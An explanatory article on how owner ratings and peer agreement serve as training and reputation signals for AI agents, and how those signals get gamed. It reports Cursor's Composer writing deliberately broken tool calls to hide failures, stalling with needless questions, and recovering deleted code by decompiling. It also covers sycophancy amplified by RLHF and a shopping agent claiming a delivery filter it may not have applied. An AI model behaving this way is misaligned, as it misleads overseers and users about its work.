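# Owner Feedback and Peer Agreement as Training and Reputation Signals for AI Agents, and How They Are Gamed

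## How ratings and peer comparisons become training and reputation signals

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a company's accounting software. Developers need to judge an agent's work when they train the model behind it, and customers need to judge it when they choose between agents. Checking the work is often slow and expensive, so both rely on two cheaper signals, which are how the people an agent works for rate its output and how closely that output matches what other agents produce on similar tasks. Neither signal measures correctness, so an agent or the person who runs it can raise the score without improving the work. Researchers disagree about how often that happens and what would prevent it.

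An agent's *owner* is the person or firm that runs it and that it works for. Owners rate explicitly, with a thumbs-up or a star score, and implicitly, by keeping or undoing what the agent did. An agent's *peers* are other agents, or further samples from the same model, that do the same or similar work. *Outside clients* use an agent's work without running the agent, as a restaurant does when its accountant's agent sorts the receipts. A *platform* collects ratings from owners and clients, decides how to average them and publishes the result. An owner wants honest ratings when choosing an agent and high ones when renting it out, so the same person can be harmed by inflated ratings or gain from them.

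A score can be used for training or for reputation. Training on a score changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the neural network that determine how it behaves. Using a score as reputation affects which agent gets the next job, without changing the weights. The same feedback can serve either purpose. For example, chat applications sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Some companies train future models on these choices, while others only use them to compare the models they have (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

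### Five bookkeepers

Suppose five agents classify the same 100 expenses for a small firm. All five get 80 of them right. The other 20 are equipment purchases whose cost the firm should spread over several years. Four of the agents make the plausible mistake of booking them as office supplies, while the fifth books them correctly. Against the correct ledger, the four score 80% and the fifth scores 100%. If nobody has the correct ledger and the platform scores each agent by how often it agrees with the majority, the four score 100% and the fifth scores 80%.

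The owner reads only the summaries. Four of the agents report that they classified all 100 expenses without difficulty, while the fifth reports that 20 were borderline and explains how it decided. The owner likes confident summaries and so rates the four higher than the fifth.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Summary | Owner's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 80% | 100% | confident | higher |
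| The fifth | 100% | 80% | flags 20 hard cases | lower |

Owner ratings and peer agreement both rank the only fully correct agent last. They also penalize improvement. If one of the other four agents learns the right rule for equipment, three of the five still make the mistake, so its agreement with the majority drops from 100% to 80%. The majority answer changes only when a second agent also learns the rule.

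The example was constructed so that four agents make the same 20 mistakes. If every agent kept the same accuracy but no two were wrong about the same expense, the majority would be right on all 100 expenses, and the agreement score would rank the fifth agent first. Whether peer agreement helps or hurts here depends entirely on whether the errors overlap, which nobody can tell from the agreement scores alone.

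### From a rating to a change in the weights

The standard way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey the procedure from a statistician's point of view. In outline:

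1. The model gets a task and produces an output, or more often two outputs for the same task.
2. A person rates the output, or picks the better of the two.
3. The developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that predicts such judgements, because no one can pay people to rate every output that training will generate. Usually this is a language model with its final layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, the reward.
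4. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that outputs with a high predicted reward become more likely.

The developer then often collects new ratings on the changed model and repeats the process. Lambert explains that models differ in their habits, so ratings of a model's own recent outputs are a more robust guide than ratings of another model's.

Step 3 needs a rule for turning choices into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $x$ for the task, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two outputs and $r$ for the reward. The model assumes that a rater prefers $y_1$ with probability

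$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two outputs have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be chosen, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. The developer fits the reward model by finding the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged. A reward therefore has no fixed zero point and no threshold that marks an output as good enough.

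Suppose the bookkeeping owner picks the confident summary over the cautious one three times out of four. Then $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.75$, which gives a reward gap of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, without using the ledger.

Step 4 can make the bias a good deal worse. Training maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

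Here $\pi$ is the agent's distribution over outputs, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\tau}$. Suppose the agent begins by writing confident and cautious summaries equally often. With $\tau = 1$, the odds become 3 to 1, which matches the owner's preference. With $\tau = 1/4$, the odds become $3^4$ to 1, so the agent writes the confident summary about 99% of the time and almost never admits doubt, even though the owner's preference was mild.

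*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the general version. Training on a reward makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with the exponential weight across the starting model's outputs. The paper focuses on sycophancy, which it treats as endorsing a person's false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any behaviour one can define. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so the 99% is a limit rather than a prediction of what training will produce.

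A peer-agreement score can be computed by counting answers, so the developer needs no human rater or reward model. The agent earns 1 when its answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The fifth bookkeeper would average 0.8 under this rule, and the weight updates would push it toward booking equipment as office supplies.

### Single thumbs, pairs and rankings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that companies' free feedback from users is mostly a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, to which pairwise RLHF does not directly apply.

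A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output reflects the rater's generosity and how pleasant the task is, as well as the quality of the output. These influences cancel out when the same person compares two outputs for the same task, because they affect both. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's production chatbots, reports that the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied a lot between kinds of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict thumbs fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the answer. Users also tended to rate the final answer but not an early clarifying question, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. The team used its thumbs models as one extra score for choosing among candidate answers and did not train directly against them.

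Single labels are plentiful, though any one kind of reaction can be rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on heart reactions to Meta's assistant. Only about one message in a thousand had received a heart. They assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to a tenth, and trained a classifier, without a Bradley-Terry step, to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart.

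Training can also skip the reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the model's weights directly from labels of "desirable" or "undesirable". On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat a leading method that learns from pairs. The main comparison made the single labels by splitting existing pairs in two, so it is good evidence that the form of the label is no great handicap, but rather little evidence about how well the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of hurried customers would work.

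Pairwise comparisons have their own problems. Bradley-Terry assumes that preferences never run in a circle, that one number captures them, and that it doesn't matter who is rating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that practice often violates them. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) found a circular component in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. It was larger than chance would produce, and no single reward can represent it. Xing's more worrying point is that raters may split evenly either because two outputs are equally good or because the difference is hard to spot, and the formula assigns the same small gap in both cases, however many votes there are. For example, a careful ledger and a careless one can look like a tie to an owner who doesn't open them.

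Winning a comparison also doesn't make an output correct because, as Lambert stresses, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. If the owner compares ledgers from two of the four bookkeepers and each has the same 20 mistakes, the owner will still pick one.

Reputation scores use much the same statistics as reward learning. Liu and colleagues note that both rely on paired comparisons, but arena-style rankings compare models where reward learning compares individual answers. For platforms picking the best few candidates from a large pool, Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, recommend starting with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to roughly identify the good candidates, then using pairwise comparisons to order those near the cutoff. Thumbs ratings are poor at separating close contenders, and Goldberger and Rudi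 observe that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control the outcome. Ratings and agreement scores are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for a goal, and both training and ranking reward agents for raising them. If agents optimise a proxy far enough, results on the actual goal may stop improving and start to get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between proxy and goal can break.

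The *regressional* form requires only noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, then choosing the highest proxy score also favors lucky errors. On a platform with 100 agents, each of which truly pleases 80% of its clients and has 25 ratings, there is about a 94% chance that at least one agent will show 24 or 25 thumbs-up. A client who hires that agent will still get one that pleases 80% of its clients. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is usually mild, since the higher-rated agent is still the better bet whenever agents differ in quality and the errors are well behaved. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are more common than very large merits, then a higher score goes with *lower* quality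 among the top scorers.

In the *extremal* form, the proxy tracked the goal over the range people had observed, but optimisation moves outside that range. A reward model learns from ordinary answers that people rated, and training then searches through text that nobody rated. Lambert describes models that learned to raise their reward by repeating rare tokens (fragments of words), an accident of how the reward model had learned. This kind of failure is hard to foresee because the proxy looks fine until training reaches text unlike the rated answers.

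The *causal* form arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, and someone then optimises the proxy. Users of Meta's assistant often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, though saying goodbye early does not make a conversation better. After Han and colleagues trained on predicted hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version, which said goodbye turn after turn in some conversations.

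The *adversarial* form involves another party pursuing its own aims. If a platform ranks five bookkeeping agents by how often they agree with the majority, an operator who runs three of them can give all three the same rule for doubtful cases and win every vote, whether or not the rule is right. Posting fake ratings is a cruder way to achieve the same result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of how reward models fail under heavy optimization, left this form out on the grounds that the models of the time were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and warned that its results might not hold once models were.

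Training and reputation are subject to different forms of Goodhart's law. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selecting on a proxy is enough to produce the regressional and extremal forms, while the causal form requires an intervention that changes the system. A platform that only ranks existing agents is selecting. Training adds the causal form because it intervenes by changing the agent to raise its score. Operators have good reason to respond to a ranking, and it stays pure selection only as long as they do not.

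### Four views and the questions between them

One view is that developers should train and rank agents on ratings from the people they work for, with corrections for known biases, because those people know best what they want. A second view is that agents should be judged against their peers, because having other agents repeat a task costs far less than having a person check it, and the most common answer is usually better than a typical single answer. A third view is that agents should be rewarded for reports that help predict what their peers report, rather than for matching them. The rules for these rewards are designed to make honesty the best strategy even when no one knows the right answer. A fourth view is that no rating or comparison should be trusted until someone has compared it with checked results, at least on a sample.

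Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether an owner's approval still tracks correctness once an agent is rewarded for winning it, and whether the person rating the work can see what the agent did or only its account of it. It is also about whether peers make independent mistakes or the same ones, like the four bookkeepers, and about who controls the ratings and what they gain from a false one.

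## The case for learning from the people an agent works for

In standard RLHF, the human judgements usually come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. The annotators never have to act on the answers they rate, and the guidelines reflect what the developer's researchers think a good answer is. Han and colleagues argue that this approach stops working once a product has a very large number of users, whose goals and values often differ from those of expert annotators. On this view, someone who wants a good bookkeeping agent should get feedback from the people whose books it keeps.

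In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post from the company behind the Cursor code editor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain why they prefer training with real people to building a model that plays the user. Coding agents mostly train in simulated software projects. Developers can simulate a computer very closely, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, so an agent that trains with an artificial user also learns from the errors in the simulation.

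Real use also supplies constant evidence from people who have to deal with bad results. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at the Chinese company Tencent, where more than 10,000 programmers a day each trigger about 273 requests for suggestions. A programmer who is responsible for the code has to repair a flawed suggestion, and the repaired version shows what the agent should have written. *Echo* adds that most expert problem-solving happens in private projects and never reaches the public text that models learn from. This may be the best argument for learning from the people an agent works for, because hiring better annotators would not solve that problem.

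### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback, needs one reaction as a proxy for satisfaction. They tested how well the heart ("love"), thumbs-up and thumbs-down in Meta's assistant each predicted whether new users would stay. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Hearts were also easy to interpret, and although they were rare, Meta had enough traffic to collect plenty of them.

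The reward model trained on hearts predicted them well. The team used it to score ten candidate models on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each model's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, and the team recommends checking the score before releasing any new model. But none of the ten was trained directly on hearts, so the correlation shows only that the reward model can predict hearts for models that aren't optimized for them.

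To test the effect of training on hearts, the team made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three trained on a helpfulness score with weight 0.7 and a safety score with weight 0.3, both learned from annotators. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Responses with "bye" |
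|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for the larger gain and about 1% to 19% for the smaller. Han and colleagues computed these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the intervals should probably be wider, and the smaller gain could be close to zero.

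They describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero, so the gap between scores is more informative. If these are raw scores, the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions means the helpfulness model predicts that an annotator would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is real but modest, and a defender of user feedback could reply that annotators' taste is the standard in dispute.

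That reply is less convincing because the model learned little of substance from hearts. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, since few people send a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Removing such examples from the data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety score to counteract this.

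Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which fits their tendency to say goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high. In a weighted sum, a more lovable answer can score as well as a more helpful one.

### From buttons to behaviour

Users have to stop what they are doing to give a heart or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, but the developer has to infer what it means. A programmer may delete a suggestion because it was wrong or because the plan changed.

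People's mouse and eye movements carry some information about which answers they prefer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, by webcam, the gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals to the text raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. That still leaves many errors, and a webcam is a lot to ask of a customer.

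Cursor first trained on implicit feedback with Tab, its autocomplete tool, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

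$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and staying silent otherwise. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), with fewer interruptions. That seems to be a real improvement, which annotators rating suggestions one at a time might have missed.

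Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out whole tasks. Cursor trains it in real time by collecting billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turning their responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, runs tests to check that nothing has got much worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Because it is so short, the rewards come from a version close to the one being trained, which makes training easier and lowers the risk of overoptimisation.

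In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues don't report the underlying rates or margins of error, so it is hard to know how much these changes matter to a working programmer. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in complaints. Still, an edit's survival in the code reflects what a programmer wants much more closely than a heart does.

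Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. An agent calls a tool by writing a command in a set format, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to write a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

The other trick exploited the part of the reward that depended on edits. Composer could not lose points for code it did not write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but stopping never earned a higher reward, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor changed the reward function until the editing rate was stable, though the post does not describe the new formula.

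Scoring inaction as zero is harmless in Tab, where users lose little when it makes no suggestion. When someone has asked for a change, doing nothing is a failure and must be scored as one. Meta's chatbots had the opposite problem and asked too few questions, because users rarely rated clarifying questions and often reacted to farewells with hearts. The difference came from which parts of the conversation affected the reward, and probably not from programmers liking questions more than other users do.

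### Do users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives an agent more to exploit, since any step between a person's reaction and the reward may have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real people with work to do will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is true by definition, and it doesn't cover hacks, which occur when the reward fails to capture what users want. Their argument therefore depends on users noticing the problem and on their complaints reaching the developer by some route other than the reward.

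According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot coding assistant for the share of suggestions that developers accepted. This could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. The acceptance rate alone would not have revealed the problem, but developers said that the measure didn't reflect their needs, and GitHub began to count how many suggested characters they accepted and kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then erred the other way, writing long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

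Users are also good at spotting odd language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal that favoured such words. OpenAI later removed both the signal and the "Nerdy" personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that some users, like the company, had noticed the habit. Explaining it was much harder, and GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause. Staff saw the goblins again as soon as they tested that model. Users also complained about the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

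Composer's needless questions were harder for a user to recognise. Any one of them could look sensible, and the user could not know that last week's version would have made the edit without asking. The problem was visible in the overall editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues say they caught it "through monitoring". They don't say who found the broken tool calls. A user might have seen the task fail, but would have had trouble telling a deliberately broken command from an ordinary mistake, and an interface that hides tool calls leaves even more room for deception. To understand why the agent was breaking its commands, someone had to know that Cursor was discarding examples with broken tool calls.

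Cursor's team also caught problems in another model by monitoring its training. During the simulated training described in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using no tools except the terminal. The team added rewards to discourage both behaviors. A programmer would probably have noticed the comments, but perhaps not the choice of tools.

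Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes subtler cases. The company had deleted features from software projects and asked the model to write them again. In one project the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with AI agents that monitor training. No users were involved, so the cases don't refute a claim about live training. But users probably wouldn't have complained, since someone who had lost a function might be delighted to get it back this way. It was cheating only because the exercise was supposed to teach the model to write the code itself.

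When users do complain, the complaint may be hard to use. *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026) is a thread on Cursor's forum in which a programmer reports that the agent goes in circles and makes superficial fixes. The programmer suspects the five-hour updates but isn't sure. One post is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the updates, but it shows how little a user can diagnose when the model may have changed earlier that day.

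Meta's experiment is the hardest case for Cursor's reply. Real users could see the repeated goodbyes, yet the version that produced them earned the most hearts. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations. Most messages never receive a heart, so people who disliked being sent away had none to withdraw, and their annoyance hardly affected the score. A developer who relied on the live figures would have chosen the version where the problem was worst.

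Users are therefore useful critics of what they can see, provided someone reads their complaints. They are much less likely to notice that the agent has started doing something more or less often, or that it withheld a better answer.

### Corrections, purchases and criticism

Some reactions give an agent much more information than approval or disapproval. A thumbs-down from a bookkeeping client shows that something in the ledger was wrong, but if the client moves a laptop from office supplies to equipment, the agent can learn which entry was wrong and where it belonged.

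*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to learn from users' edits in the logs of writing and coding assistants. A developer can use the edited text as an example to imitate, treat it as preferred to the original, or turn the edit into a reward. The paper tests these methods with simulated users whose preferences the agent must infer from their edits. It also allows for the people in the logs to differ from those the agent will serve later, which matters because a correction made by one client may be wrong for another.

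At Tencent, Dong and colleagues trained an agent on the code that real programmers ended up with. When the agent makes a suggestion, their system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on or changes that surrounding text, the system takes the text now between the two passages as the answer the agent should have given. A language model trims this to the part that was needed at the time of the suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe code. The agent then learns to reproduce the result directly, so there is no reward model for it to exploit.

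Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, the model trained this way reached 37.6%, against 25.0% for the earlier one. Dong and colleagues call their measures "un-gamifiable", but GitHub's experience with acceptance rates gives some reason to doubt this. The share of code written by AI rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, so part of the gain in acceptance may have come from making fewer or shorter suggestions, which can still be useful. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround instead of the best solution. It can also contain errors that nobody noticed, and the model gets no correction for those.

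A user's criticism can tell an agent what to change even when the user doesn't fix the work themselves. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the *evaluative* part of a reply, which shows whether the last action was good, from the *directive* part, which shows how it should have been different. "You should have checked the file first" contains both, while "Thanks, looks good" is only evaluative.

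Their system uses the two parts differently. A judge model reads the user's reply and votes +1, −1 or 0 on the agent's action, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply also contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original request and computes how likely the same model is to produce each word with the hint. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward those. Suppose an agent would start by opening the file 20% of the time without the hint and 90% of the time with it. The update raises the 20% figure at the step where the agent went wrong, while a thumbs-down would lower the probability of the whole response.

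In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents adapted to individual users' preferences in about ten sessions. The users were simulated, so the tests show that the method can work, but not how well it works with real people, who are vaguer and change their minds. Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5 and constructed the hints itself.

Detailed criticism can also do more damage when it is wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that methods that keep the full critique retain the richest signal, but that models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately. For example, if a client insisted that laptops are office supplies, the bookkeeping agent would quickly learn to misclassify them.

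There is good evidence that users supply information that models lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a vital detail. They asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. For complaints from real conversations, the share fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

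The results on planted errors are more reliable because the feedback was known to point at a real mistake. On the real conversations, an AI judge checked whether the new answer addressed the user's complaint, a test that is easier to pass for a model that has seen the complaint. The judge also agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations, with a kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

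Don-Yehiya and colleagues also offer an explanation for why earlier studies found user feedback unhelpful. They took the real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge to choose between the two answers without seeing the feedback. The judge picked the corrected answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. If that holds more widely, a developer who replaces users with an AI judge will lose some of the most valuable corrections. Some feedback, though, should not change the model for everyone, and a filter judged that only about 48% of the real feedback would apply to all users asking the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan needs a different recipe, but other users may not.

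Purchases are a different kind of evidence, harder to make carelessly because they cost the buyer money. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared purchases with criticism typed into the chat, using logs from a shopping agent on the Chinese site JD.com. They rewarded one model for placing the purchased item near the top of its recommendations. They trained another on criticism, using hints much as Wang and colleagues did, and a third on both.

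| Training signal | Bought item ranked first | User's concern resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.8% | 54% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 57% |
| Criticism | 27.8% | 60% |
| Purchases, then criticism | 42.1% | 60% |

Training on purchases improved the agent's recommendations but did little for its replies, while training on criticism did the reverse. A purchase doesn't reveal which part of the conversation helped, and a complaint about delivery times contains little information about which of fifty jackets someone will buy. Training on purchases alone may have made the agent worse at handling complaints that it had ignored a stated requirement. It resolved 45% of them, down from 52%, but the test had only 65 such cases, so the drop could be due to chance.

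An AI judge decided whether each concern was resolved, and one of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how it could accept an assurance that might be false. A customer wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day. The original agent offered sets from several brands as same-day delivery, although they were listed as arriving the next day. The trained agent told the customer it had filtered for same-day delivery, and the judge marked the problem as solved. Two of its three recommendations were from brands in the original list. They may have been different products, but the reply alone doesn't show that, and the customer would not know whether the delivery date was right until the parcel came.

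## The case for judging an agent against its peers

Comparing several agents' results on the same job helps an owner tell whether a poor result reflects a poor agent or a hard job. But judging agents against their peers can mean two different practices. A platform can rank agents on a common measure, such as the share of expenses each one books correctly, or it can reward each agent for giving the answer that most of the others give. In the bookkeeping example, ranking by accuracy puts the fifth agent first, while rewarding agreement puts it last. Only ranking requires someone to measure each agent's work.

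### Ranking agents on the same work

Economists call it relative performance evaluation when an employer judges workers partly by how others did. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed a simple form, a contest in which the worker with the higher output gets a larger fixed prize, however narrow the win. When they consider luck that workers share, they treat measured output as

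$$q_i = \mu_i + \rho + \nu_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is what worker $i$ contributes, $\rho$ is luck or measurement error that affects everyone doing that work, and $\nu_i$ is worker $i$'s private luck. Subtracting one worker's output from another's removes $\rho$. The noise that remains has variance $2\sigma_\nu^2$, compared with $\sigma_\rho^2 + \sigma_\nu^2$ when the employer looks at one worker alone. Comparison therefore reduces noise when shared luck varies more than private luck. Otherwise it adds noise, because it brings in the rival's private luck.

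Suppose one bookkeeping agent books 84% of expenses correctly in a typical month and another books 80%. Some clients keep messier receipts than others, which shifts an agent's score by about ten points, and luck that affects only that agent shifts it by about three (both figures are standard deviations). If the agents work for different clients and both effects follow a bell curve, the better agent gets the higher score only 61% of the time. This rises to 83% if they do the same client's books. A platform can therefore learn more about which agent is better by sometimes giving both the same job than by comparing their scores from different clients.

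Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that comparing workers is useful only for the information it adds, and that competition has no value in itself. In a later lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he explains the general principle that another measurement is worth using if and only if it adds information about what the worker did. A colleague's results can do this, even though the worker can't control them, because they reveal something about the conditions both faced.

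Comparing agents removes only the errors that affect all of them equally, such as a strict client taking a star off every rating. A client's preference for confident summaries favours some agents over others, so it still biases a ranking based on owner ratings.

### Sabotage and collusion

Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants don't communicate or collude, and their model gives no one a way to harm a rival. In a real workplace, people can rise in a ranking by sabotaging their rivals. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, give examples such as refusing to cooperate, hiding information, passing on false information and destroying tools that others need. Saboteurs conceal what they do, so the researchers studied sabotage in a laboratory. One participant set the prizes, and three others competed for them. Each competitor chose how much effort to make, which raised their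 own output, and how much sabotage to commit, which lowered the output of both rivals. Effort and sabotage both rose when the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes was wider.

The theory behind the experiment predicts that, if the prize gap is $\Delta$, each competitor will choose $7\Delta/24$ units of effort and $\Delta/12$ of sabotage. That is much less sabotage than effort, but each unit of sabotage reduces the output of both rivals, so together the three competitors destroy four-sevenths of what their effort produces.

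Real participants committed less sabotage when the instructions called it "sabotage". Letting everyone exchange messages also reduced it, because the groups agreed on equal prizes and higher output. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, likewise argues that smaller pay gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour when rewards depend on comparisons. A platform could apply this by dividing jobs among several good agents instead of giving them all to the top-ranked one.

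Workers can also collude by all doing less. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) used personnel data and found that the average worker was at least 50% more productive when paid for their own output than when paid relative to others. Under relative pay, working harder reduced colleagues' earnings, and people held back, especially when they worked alongside friends. They did this only when they could monitor one another, so simple kindness doesn't explain it.

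How far these problems carry over to AI agents depends on the setup. Five agents that work on separate copies of a ledger can't alter one another's entries, but agents that share files or exchange messages can. Comparison can also discourage helpful behaviour. For example, if one agent persuaded a client to keep clearer receipts, every agent's accuracy would rise, so that agent would gain nothing in the ranking.

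### Why a majority can be better than its members

The case for rewarding agreement starts with a calculation about juries. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

If five agents judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. A larger group strengthens both effects. With fifteen agents, the figures are 99.6% and 21%.

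Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because agents that are wrong may give different wrong answers. Suppose again that five agents are each right 40% of the time, but no two ever make the same mistake. Two correct answers are then enough to win the vote, and the most common answer is right at least 66% of the time.

Both calculations depend on independence. If five agents always gave the same answer, the majority would be no more accurate than one agent.

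### Training on a majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use this idea to train a model on questions without known answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the procedure works as follows:

1. The model produces 64 answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and finds the most common one.
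3. Each answer that matches this result gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. To save computing, the developers train on only 32 of the 64.
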